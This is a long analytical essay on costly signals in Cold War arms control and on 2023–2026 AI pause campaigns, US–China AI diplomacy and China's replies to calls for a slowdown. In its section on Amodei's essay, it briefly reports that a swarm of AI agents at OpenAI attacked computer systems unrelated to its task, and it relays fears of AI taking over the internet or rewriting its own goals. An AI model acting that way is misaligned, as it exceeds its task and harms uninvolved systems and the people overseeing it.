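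In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (1993), Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff used monthly event data to compare Gorbachev's arrival, his unilateral initiatives and American pressure as causes of the change in Soviet behaviour. They found that Moscow became abruptly and lastingly more cooperative when Gorbachev took over, even after allowing for American behaviour at the time. No other change of Soviet leader had a permanent effect. The result was almost as strong when they dated the change to December 1984, when Chernenko was ill and Gorbachev was already chairing leadership meetings.

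In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, about twenty Soviet initiatives, from the 1985 pause in missile deployments onwards, had no additional effect on Soviet behaviour. This is weaker evidence against GRIT than it looks, because Osgood wanted to know whether such steps would change the rival's behaviour.

Their evidence on American pressure is mixed. American behaviour did not become measurably more hostile when Reagan took office, since relations had already soured under Carter. Soviet behaviour did follow American behaviour more closely under Reagan than it had in the 1970s. American firmness may have made Moscow pay more attention, but the closer link does not prove that firmness made Moscow more cooperative.

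### Cheap and costly signals

Event data record what a government did but not whether its rival believed it was sincere. To explain that belief, political scientists distinguish between cheap and costly signals. A cheap signal, such as a general statement in favour of peace, is one that an insincere government would send about as readily as a sincere one. A costly signal requires a government to give up something that an insincere one would not. Even a large sacrifice proves little if both kinds of government would make it. The same test applies to Chinese statements about slowing AI development.

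Andrew Kydd put this idea into a formal model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a book five years later. In the model, two states each know their own intentions but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes illustrate it with simple numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either kind loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets nothing if neither cooperates. With these numbers, a benign state would cooperate in a single round only if it thought the other was more likely to be benign than hostile.

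In Kydd's model, states play two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be higher or lower than in the second. If the first-round stakes are very low, a hostile state may cooperate to win its rival's trust and exploit it later, so its cooperation proves little. If they are very high, even a benign state may be too afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, benign states will risk cooperating, but hostile ones will exploit their rival. Both kinds lose equally from being exploited, but only a hostile state gives up something it wants by cooperating.

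Kydd concludes that benign states can always find suitable stakes, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Very suspicious states need to start with smaller stakes. This partly supports Osgood's preference for modest steps, but the steps must still be large enough that a hostile state would be unwilling to take them.

Applying the model to Gorbachev, he argues that the Soviet leader won American trust only through costly signals, such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leadership that still wanted to expand would have been very reluctant to give up either position. The test moratorium was much easier to reverse.

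The unequal cuts in the INF Treaty seem to fall between these cases. A hostile Soviet Union would have disliked giving up more missiles than the United States did and letting inspectors into its bases. But its advantage in conventional forces, which worried Nixon and Kissinger, might have made the bargain acceptable anyway. Gorbachev's announcement of conventional cuts in December 1988 is harder to explain this way.

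The dates raise a problem for the view that trust produced the treaty. Soviet troops began their final withdrawal from Afghanistan in May 1988, five months after the signing, and the large withdrawals from eastern Europe came later. If Kydd is right about which acts persuaded Washington, much of the trust came after the treaty. Greiner takes nearly the opposite view in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, arguing that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other.

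Greiner may be right about the two leaders. But Gates still distrusted Gorbachev's intentions in November 1987, many Republicans agreed with him, and the Senate approved the treaty anyway. The treaty was limited and allowed inspections, so American officials could accept it without first agreeing about what Gorbachev wanted. His compliance could then help them judge his intentions.

### Whether people believe costly signals

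Kydd argues against offensive realists, scholars who think that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Greiner shows how strong the habit of preparing for the worst was among Cold War strategists, some of whom treated even a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty. Anyone who reasons that way will learn nothing from a rival's concession, however much the rival gives up.

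Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played it as a game for money at Purdue University. A computer assigned each player benign or hostile payoffs and told them the odds that their partner was benign. After the opening round, players guessed whether their partner was benign or hostile.

As predicted, cooperation was a better sign of a benign player when the opening stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the opening round was worth a fifth as much as the next one, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Players also became more confident in a partner who had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating after an opening round with intermediate stakes.

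But players cooperated much less often than Kydd's model predicts. Even when they had a two-in-three chance of a benign partner, benign pairs cooperated in the final round at most 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was only one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Some players were also too pessimistic. They refused to cooperate when it would have benefited them, gained less confidence from their partner's cooperation, and were worse at guessing who was benign.

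Students playing for about a dollar a round may not behave like ministers, who have more experience and more advice. The computer also gave the students the odds, which ministers have to guess. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt Kydd's claim that initial mistrust hardly matters, but we cannot use it to estimate how far a real government would fall short of the model.

A costly signal can also divide its audience. *Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, tested Americans' reactions to the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals were most reassuring to the people who had needed the least reassurance, so the signals increased disagreement. Something similar may have happened in 1987, when Gorbachev's concessions delighted much of the Western public and made some conservatives more suspicious.

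### A constructed example

A simple hypothetical example can show how protest and a rival's concession might work together. Its numbers are not estimates of anything that happened in the 1980s.

A government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its rival is sincere. It gains 4 by cooperating with a sincere rival, loses 6 by cooperating with an insincere one, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sincere, the expected value of cooperating is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.6, so the government refuses.

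Now suppose protest reduces the government's payoff from refusal to −2, through lost votes or trouble with allies. The government will cooperate if 10*p* − 6 is greater than −2, so *p* must be above 0.4. It still believes *p* is 0.3, so protest alone fails.

Suppose instead that there is no protest but the rival makes a concession, which 90 per cent of sincere rivals and 40 per cent of insincere ones would make. Of 100 possible rivals, 27 of the 30 sincere ones concede, as do 28 of the 70 insincere ones. The probability that a rival who concedes is sincere is therefore 27/55, or 0.49. This is still below 0.6, so the concession alone is not enough either. But it is above 0.4, so the government cooperates if there is both a protest and a concession.

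| Case | Belief that the rival is sincere | Belief needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protest nor concession | 0.30 | 0.60 | Refusal |
| Protest alone | 0.30 | 0.40 | Refusal |
| Concession alone | 0.49 | 0.60 | Refusal |
| Protest and concession | 0.49 | 0.40 | Cooperation |
| Stronger protest alone, so that refusal costs 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cooperation |
| Protest, and a concession that 80% of insincere rivals would make | 0.33 | 0.40 | Refusal |
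| No protest, and a concession that only 10% of insincere rivals would make | 0.79 | 0.60 | Cooperation |
| No protest, the original concession, and inspections that halve the possible loss | 0.49 | 0.43 | Cooperation |

The conditional explanation holds for only some of these numbers. If the penalty for refusal is 4, protest succeeds without any concession. The West German election of March 1983 suggests the real penalty was lower, since Kohl's coalition supported the missiles and won.

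A rival's failure to concede is also evidence about its sincerity. In the example, only 3 of the 30 sincere rivals would make no concession, compared with 42 of the 70 insincere ones. If the rival has had the chance to concede and has not, the government's belief that it is sincere falls to 3/45, or about 0.07, and even the stronger protest fails. By 1983 Moscow had refused every proposal to give up the SS-20, so Western governments had some reason to become more suspicious while the marches were growing.

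Western applause can make a concession less convincing. If the prospect of good publicity would lead 80 per cent of insincere rivals to concede, a government that sees a concession should raise its belief that the rival is sincere only to 27/83, or about 0.33. The administration suspected that the test moratorium was such a gesture. A movement that praises every friendly move from the other side may therefore weaken the evidence it needs. It would do better to ask for acts that an insincere government would avoid.

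If only 10 per cent of insincere rivals would make the concession, the government's belief that its rival is sincere rises to 27/34, or 0.79, and it cooperates without any protest. Inspections can have a similar effect by limiting what the government stands to lose. If they cut the loss from 6 to 3, the government needs a belief of only 3/7, or 0.43, and the original concession is enough.

Protest matters most for concessions that are only fairly convincing. Without protest, a concession that 90 per cent of sincere rivals would make is enough to justify reciprocating only if fewer than about 26 per cent of insincere rivals would make it too. When protest adds a penalty of 2 for refusing, that limit rises to about 58 per cent. The INF concessions could plausibly have fallen between these two limits, but nobody has a good way to estimate the percentages.

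In the case where protest and concession succeed together, the government's belief is 0.49 and cooperation has an expected value of about −1.1. The government accepts only because refusing would hurt it more at home. By its own estimates, protest has pushed it into a bad bet, which is what supporters of the adversary argument fear. The only answer is that those estimates may be wrong. A government may undervalue an end to the arms race, or be too suspicious, like the players in the experiment who lost money by refusing to cooperate.

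### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that the government would like to cooperate with a sincere rival. Reagan's government did not want a test ban even if the Soviets were sincere, because it wanted to test new weapons. Suppose cooperating with a sincere rival meant a loss of 3 instead of a gain of 4, and protest made refusing a loss of 2. The government would then refuse even if it were certain the rival was sincere. Game theorists call this preference "deadlock". Better signals cannot overcome it, but enough domestic pressure could, as could linking the issue to another on which the government wants a deal.

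The example also leaves out pressure against cooperating. If conservative anger reduced the government's payoff from accepting the offer by 1, the level of belief it needed to accept under protest would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, just enough to make it refuse again. Reagan could probably accept the INF Treaty with less political damage than a Democratic president could have, because his critics on the right found it harder to portray him as weak.

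A government can also change after it makes a concession. Gorbachev might have been sincere and then lost power, as he nearly did when hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991. This is another reason to prefer concessions that are hard to reverse. A successor could have resumed nuclear testing within weeks, but would have needed years to replace the missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed.

For the history of the 1980s, the example's most important omission is the effect of protest on the rival's own aims. The example fixes the starting belief that the rival is sincere at 0.3 and lets protest affect only the Western government. Suppose that years of contact with Western scientists and activists had made a sincere leadership in Moscow more likely, and that Western governments knew this and started from 0.5. The same concession would then raise their belief to 0.69, enough for cooperation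 without any protest at home. A historian who studied only the pressure on Western governments would wrongly conclude that the movement had made no difference.

The test moratorium may be an example, since Western scientists helped persuade Gorbachev to keep it going. But protest could also have encouraged even a sincere Soviet government to hold out for better terms. Neither effect appears in a model where each state begins with fixed intentions, and that assumption fits Gorbachev poorly if Stein is right about how much he learned in office.

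## 2023 to 2026: AI pause campaigns and what they ask of China

Most AI pause campaigns want China to stop as well as the United States, and some ask only for promises that would take effect if China stopped. Critics often suppose that the campaigns want the United States to stop while China continues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent, the supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. That is nearly true, but the open letter that made the idea famous called for a pause without making it conditional on China doing the same.

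### From an open letter to a treaty

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. The institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff argued that nobody would win by building systems that might be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They also admitted that the coordination they wanted would take longer than six months, so the pause they considered safe from foreign competition was too short to finish its intended work. Their argument about catching up is also much less convincing now. Qi (2026),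 in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones.

In May 2023, the volunteer network PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI. PauseAI (2024) urged individual countries, especially the United States, to immediately stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4. It emphasized the United States because nearly all the leading companies were there. But it did not expect any country or company to give up a competitive advantage for long while others kept training such models.

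It wanted a treaty that every UN member would sign to establish a long pause. A new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs. The treaty would restrict general models that had more than a trillion parameters or took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Inspectors could look for violations by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and visiting data centres.

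In its *FAQ*, PauseAI gives several reasons to think China would sign a pause agreement. It says that China already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country, and that a controlling government has more to fear from technology it cannot control. It adds that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI.

These reasons are weaker than they sound. A government can regulate chatbots closely and still want its companies to build more capable ones. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that favours a treaty, quotes the Chinese ambassador's remarks to the Security Council in July 2023. He wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". This may be the remark PauseAI has in mind, but the ambassador was asking for the means to stop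 and did not offer to do so.

The Future of Life Institute made a broader demand on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full one-sentence text. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The text does not mention China or explain who would enforce the prohibition. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said the proposal was not even a moratorium "in the usual sense".

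The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures on a statement against building superintelligence for now, including those of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The statement did not ask for a particular policy, which probably made it easier to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, still thought it useful to show publicly that so many people objected.

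The institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. That figure does not show how many would still hold this view if China went ahead. Most West Germans disliked the new American missiles in 1983, yet voters elected a government that deployed them.

Other campaigners begin with a treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about one proposed treaty, a drafter argues that it must apply worldwide because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. Racing ahead of China might give American companies only a couple of months to solve safety problems that could take far longer.

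The campaigns' most direct reply to the adversary argument is that if nobody can control superintelligence, an American victory in the race would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and each government would have a selfish reason to stop. But if the winner could control it, stopping first would look like surrender. The campaigns and their critics therefore disagree about the technology at least as much as about China, and better evidence of Chinese intentions would not settle the disagreement by itself.

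Supporters are promoting a treaty in different ways. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is collecting pledges to join its March to Stop Superintelligence, which will call for an agreement among the major powers, and will set a date once it has 100,000. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is instead trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty with China. The original Baruch Plan is an awkward model because Moscow rejected it when the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

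### Conditional promises and the marches of 2026

In September 2025 the group Stop the AI Race asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to promise to stop if every other AI company did, including those in China. According to Stop The AI Race (2026), he later said he would be open to this but that international coordination was a major obstacle. The group planned a march on 21 March 2026 to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their leaders for the same promise. Independent auditors would check that everyone had stopped. The organisers wrote that slowing down required "coordination, not unilateral action". For a march in June, the group made the same request of the companies.

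A company would risk very little by making such a promise while a Chinese halt seemed unlikely, so the promise would be weak evidence of its intentions. But Reagan's government also risked little by proposing the zero option in 1981, and by 1987 it could not easily withdraw the offer. A company that had publicly promised to stop might also find it hard to back out if China ever agreed.

The protests of autumn 2026 were small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended on 17 September. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a new group whose founders included climate activists and labour unions, organised a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that they wanted a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules, and that the San Francisco rally again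 drew about two dozen people. The slogan recalls the nuclear freeze campaign, which addressed both superpowers, whereas Irreplaceable addressed Congress.

In November European groups turned to calling for international negotiation. About 90 people gathered at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), to ask Germany to start talks with its EU partners and countries such as Britain on an agreement. Organisers called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* says they wanted Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet, to agree to end the AI arms race. A week later about 1,000 people marched in London for a pause and international regulation, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una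 pausa a la IA*.

The demands differ most in what would follow if China refused.

| Campaign | Who would have to act | If China refused |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | The few companies able to train such models | They would still pause, for six months |
| PauseAI, national pause | The United States or another single country | The pause would begin, but PauseAI would not expect it to last |
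| PauseAI, global pause | All UN members | The treaty would fail in its present form |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | The heads of the leading companies | Their promises would not take effect |
| Irreplaceable, 2026 | Congress | Congress could still impose a freeze |
| Paris march, 2026 | Trump and Xi | There would be no agreement |

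The campaigns that have answered the adversary argument most carefully have therefore made their main demand depend on China's agreement. Irreplaceable has avoided this only by asking for the kind of halt that the argument was meant to oppose.

### The adversary argument in Washington

In September 2026, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an AI moratorium after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other company heads called for slower development. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress could not impose one "because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that the United States would lose its advantage, with serious consequences for national security.

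But Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes Johnson as saying of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." The two positions are hard to reconcile, since American companies would lose ground to China whether Congress slowed them or they slowed themselves. Perhaps he expected a voluntary slowdown to be milder and easier to reverse. He may also have objected mainly to regulation and cited China as the most persuasive reason.

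Johnson expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" about AI, although he rejected a transnational agency to regulate it. He was therefore arguing against an American moratorium, but not necessarily against a mutual one. Yet without an agency or some other means of inspection, neither government could be confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the stakes more starkly, saying there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 15 September he told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete, and complained that Chinese firms were distilling American models, or training their own systems on the outputs (Revell (2026), *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He also refused to let the government become a "liability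 shield" for AI companies (Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*), so they would remain responsible for safety while the government urged them to stay ahead.

Some critics of the industry accept the same argument. Amy Kremer, a Republican who chairs the group Humans First and opposes the rapid spread of data centres, wanted safeguards "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Others want an agreement with China. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to seek one from Xi. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more warnings from engineers and scientists it would take to regulate the industry.

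Opponents of data centres have done better, though they have no answer on China. By September, state lawmakers were introducing restrictions at a record pace, mostly because of complaints about electricity costs, water and noise. Pennsylvania's governor ordered developers who wanted state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection. Such rules might slow construction, but they would not stop a company from training a more powerful model somewhere else.

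Reagan argued in 1982 that an equal freeze would favour the Soviet Union. An equal pause in AI development in 2026 would instead preserve an American lead, so China's government has the most reason to complain. A Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed complained that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

### Scientists with access in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest modern equivalent to the scientists' exchanges of the 1980s. Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a joint statement calling for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled AI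 development. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

The 2026 London declaration was narrower than the pause campaigns' demands. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warned that people with little technical skill would soon be able to carry out some cyberattacks now limited to states. They asked governments to cooperate against this and against the misuse of AI in biology, and also mentioned the danger of losing control over AI. Rival governments can agree fairly easily that they do not want terrorists or criminals to have such tools, but they would find it much harder to agree to limit themselves.

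Several Chinese scientists have gone further and signed statements by Western campaigns. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter, according to MIRI. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* and the Future of Life Institute between them name Yao and Zhang as signatories of the superintelligence statement.

Some of these people also have official connections. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises its government. The network's leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Carnegie finds this credible, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear. MIRI lists Yi Zeng among the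 leaders too.

Their signatures are weak evidence of what Beijing intends. A government that meant to race would have no strong reason to stop a few professors from signing a general statement, especially one that made China look responsible. An official order limiting a Chinese company's training would be much better evidence, because a government that meant to race would have a strong reason not to issue it.

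Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, is another point of contact because it publishes Chinese experts' views for foreign readers. MIRI relies on Concordia's 2024 interview with Yi Zeng, in which he warned that superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. Such publications help Western campaigners find sympathetic people in China, but they are not evidence that the campaigners reach Chinese officials.

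The physicians and physicists of the 1980s had contacts closer to the Soviet leadership, through Chazov and Velikhov. They also got visible results, in the Soviet test moratorium and the seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

Neither Tsinghua University nor MIRI links any Chinese decision to the dialogues or to a Western campaign. MIRI's memo dates China's willingness to discuss global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the pause letter, so the campaigns cannot have created it, though they might have encouraged it. Velikhov did not describe his part in the 1983 moratorium on anti-satellite tests until 1997, and Chinese scientists could likewise have influence today that nobody has made public.

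The earlier scientists were also asking for something easier. Gorbachev could stop nuclear tests overnight, and a private American group could bring the instruments to check that he had. Verifying a halt to AI training would require Chinese companies to admit inspectors to data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. The London declaration called for many separate measures, none of which would be as clear a sign to outsiders that Chinese policy had changed.

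### What campaigners can supply

In a post on the movement's strategy, PauseAI says it aims to build a worldwide constituency that can generate enough political will for an enforceable pause. Turnout so far falls well short of that. Politicians in the early 1980s defied crowds of hundreds of thousands and still won elections, so Johnson has little reason to fear a few dozen people in San Francisco. The polls are more encouraging for the campaigners, but they do not yet show that any politician would lose office for refusing a pause.

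Campaigners can also try to work through other governments. Gould, a PauseAI volunteer in Australia, argues that his country can influence both the United States, as an ally, and China, as a major trading partner. He first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 per cent and has since raised his estimate, but it is still far below 50. West European governments had more leverage in the 1980s because the United States needed their consent to put missiles on their territory. Neither Australia nor Germany has similar leverage over the companies building the most advanced models.

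Draft treaty terms may prove more useful than the marches if circumstances change. The zero option was years old when Moscow accepted it. PauseAI's limits on computation and its list of inspection methods could also be adopted later, although the limits would need revision because companies passed GPT-4 long ago.

Campaigners need governments to bind American companies by law, relax American export controls in return for Chinese restraint, and open Chinese data centres to inspectors. In October 2026 Washington was preparing to propose an emergency AI notification system to China, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). By November the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Bessent spoke then of "balance and reciprocity",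 the principle on which the campaigns' conditional demands depend. The channel would not require either government to slow AI development.

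## September to December 2026: China's answers to calls for a slowdown

In the autumn of 2026 the Chinese government answered calls from the heads of American companies, not from pause campaigners, to slow AI development. Chinese officials dismissed the American terms, agreed to talk about the risks and insisted that people must stay in control of AI. None of their main public acts required a Chinese company to train its models more slowly.

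### Amodei's essay and the two ministries

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

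He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He did not want to halt training, and he thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

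Amodei also wanted Washington to keep China behind by denying it advanced chips and the machines for making them, and by stopping Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. Yet he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

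An American could hold both views consistently, because a bigger lead would let American companies slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Anthropic has argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But a country that only wanted to win would ask for the same chip restrictions, so Chinese readers had little reason to take the essay as a sign of good faith. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out the contradiction in an article reproduced in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026).

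News reports said two Chinese ministries had rejected the essay, but apparently only the foreign ministry was responding to it. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the published remarks, he did not say whether China would consider a slowdown on other terms.

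On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". A commerce ministry spokesperson replied on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, that American companies did the same, and called the accusation further proof that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan quotes nearly identical words as the ministry's response to Amodei, probably by mistake. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports the two statements separately.

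The commerce ministry's statement is also the more useful one for judging Chinese intentions, because it covers how China would respond to both cooperation and pressure. In *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the two presidents had already agreed to a government dialogue on AI and that China was willing to hold professional discussions as an equal. But if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies, the spokesperson said, China would take countermeasures.

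In the week after the essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, Amodei's main worry. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). That week, by contrast, Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". He had already played down the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

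### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi visited Washington at the end of September. On the 25th, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept using "AI".

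The company heads cannot take credit for the dialogue. Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, and by July officials were planning talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing their lead. American officials had been similarly suspicious of Gorbachev's motives.

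On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covered deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempted technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly build ever more capable successors.

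On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Amodei had called for action on such rentals in an essay two months earlier, but there is no evidence that it influenced the decision. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts were concerned the curbs would test an already fragile détente.

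When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, according to Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. This account comes from China's state news agency and may flatter Xi, but Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) gives a similar picture, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

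The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

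The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by November. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently did not discuss it in Shenzhen. By early December, outsiders could not tell whether the incident channel was working.

### The proposals of 30 November and the reply from Hong Kong

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the methods for making models act as their developers intend. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He wanted a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

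OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Altman said OpenAI had already slowed its internal development, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

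Two days later Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao did not want regulators to hold back progress because of any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

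That exception could matter a great deal, because such systems are among those that worry Amodei most. Gao objected to a general slowdown, but his exception might eventually lead to narrower limits that both countries could accept. Another speaker, Gong Ke, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted the law to require AI companies to report incidents, and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

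Neither man was speaking for the government, so Gao's speech is weak evidence that Beijing will refuse to show restraint. For the same reason, Chinese professors' signatures on Western statements are weak evidence that it will agree to. But Gao is closer to policymaking than most of the signatories, and the foreign ministry had not contradicted him.

### How much the Chinese acts reveal

A government that meant to win the AI race would probably have done everything China did in the autumn, so China's actions were weak evidence of restraint or none at all.

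| Date | Chinese act | Would a government that meant to race do it too? | Value as a signal of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Offer of talks, with a threat of countermeasures | Yes, to discourage American restrictions | Cheap |
| 14 September | Criticism of Amodei's essay | Yes | None |
| Mid-September | Third safety framework | Probably, because it would also want reliable systems | Cheap |
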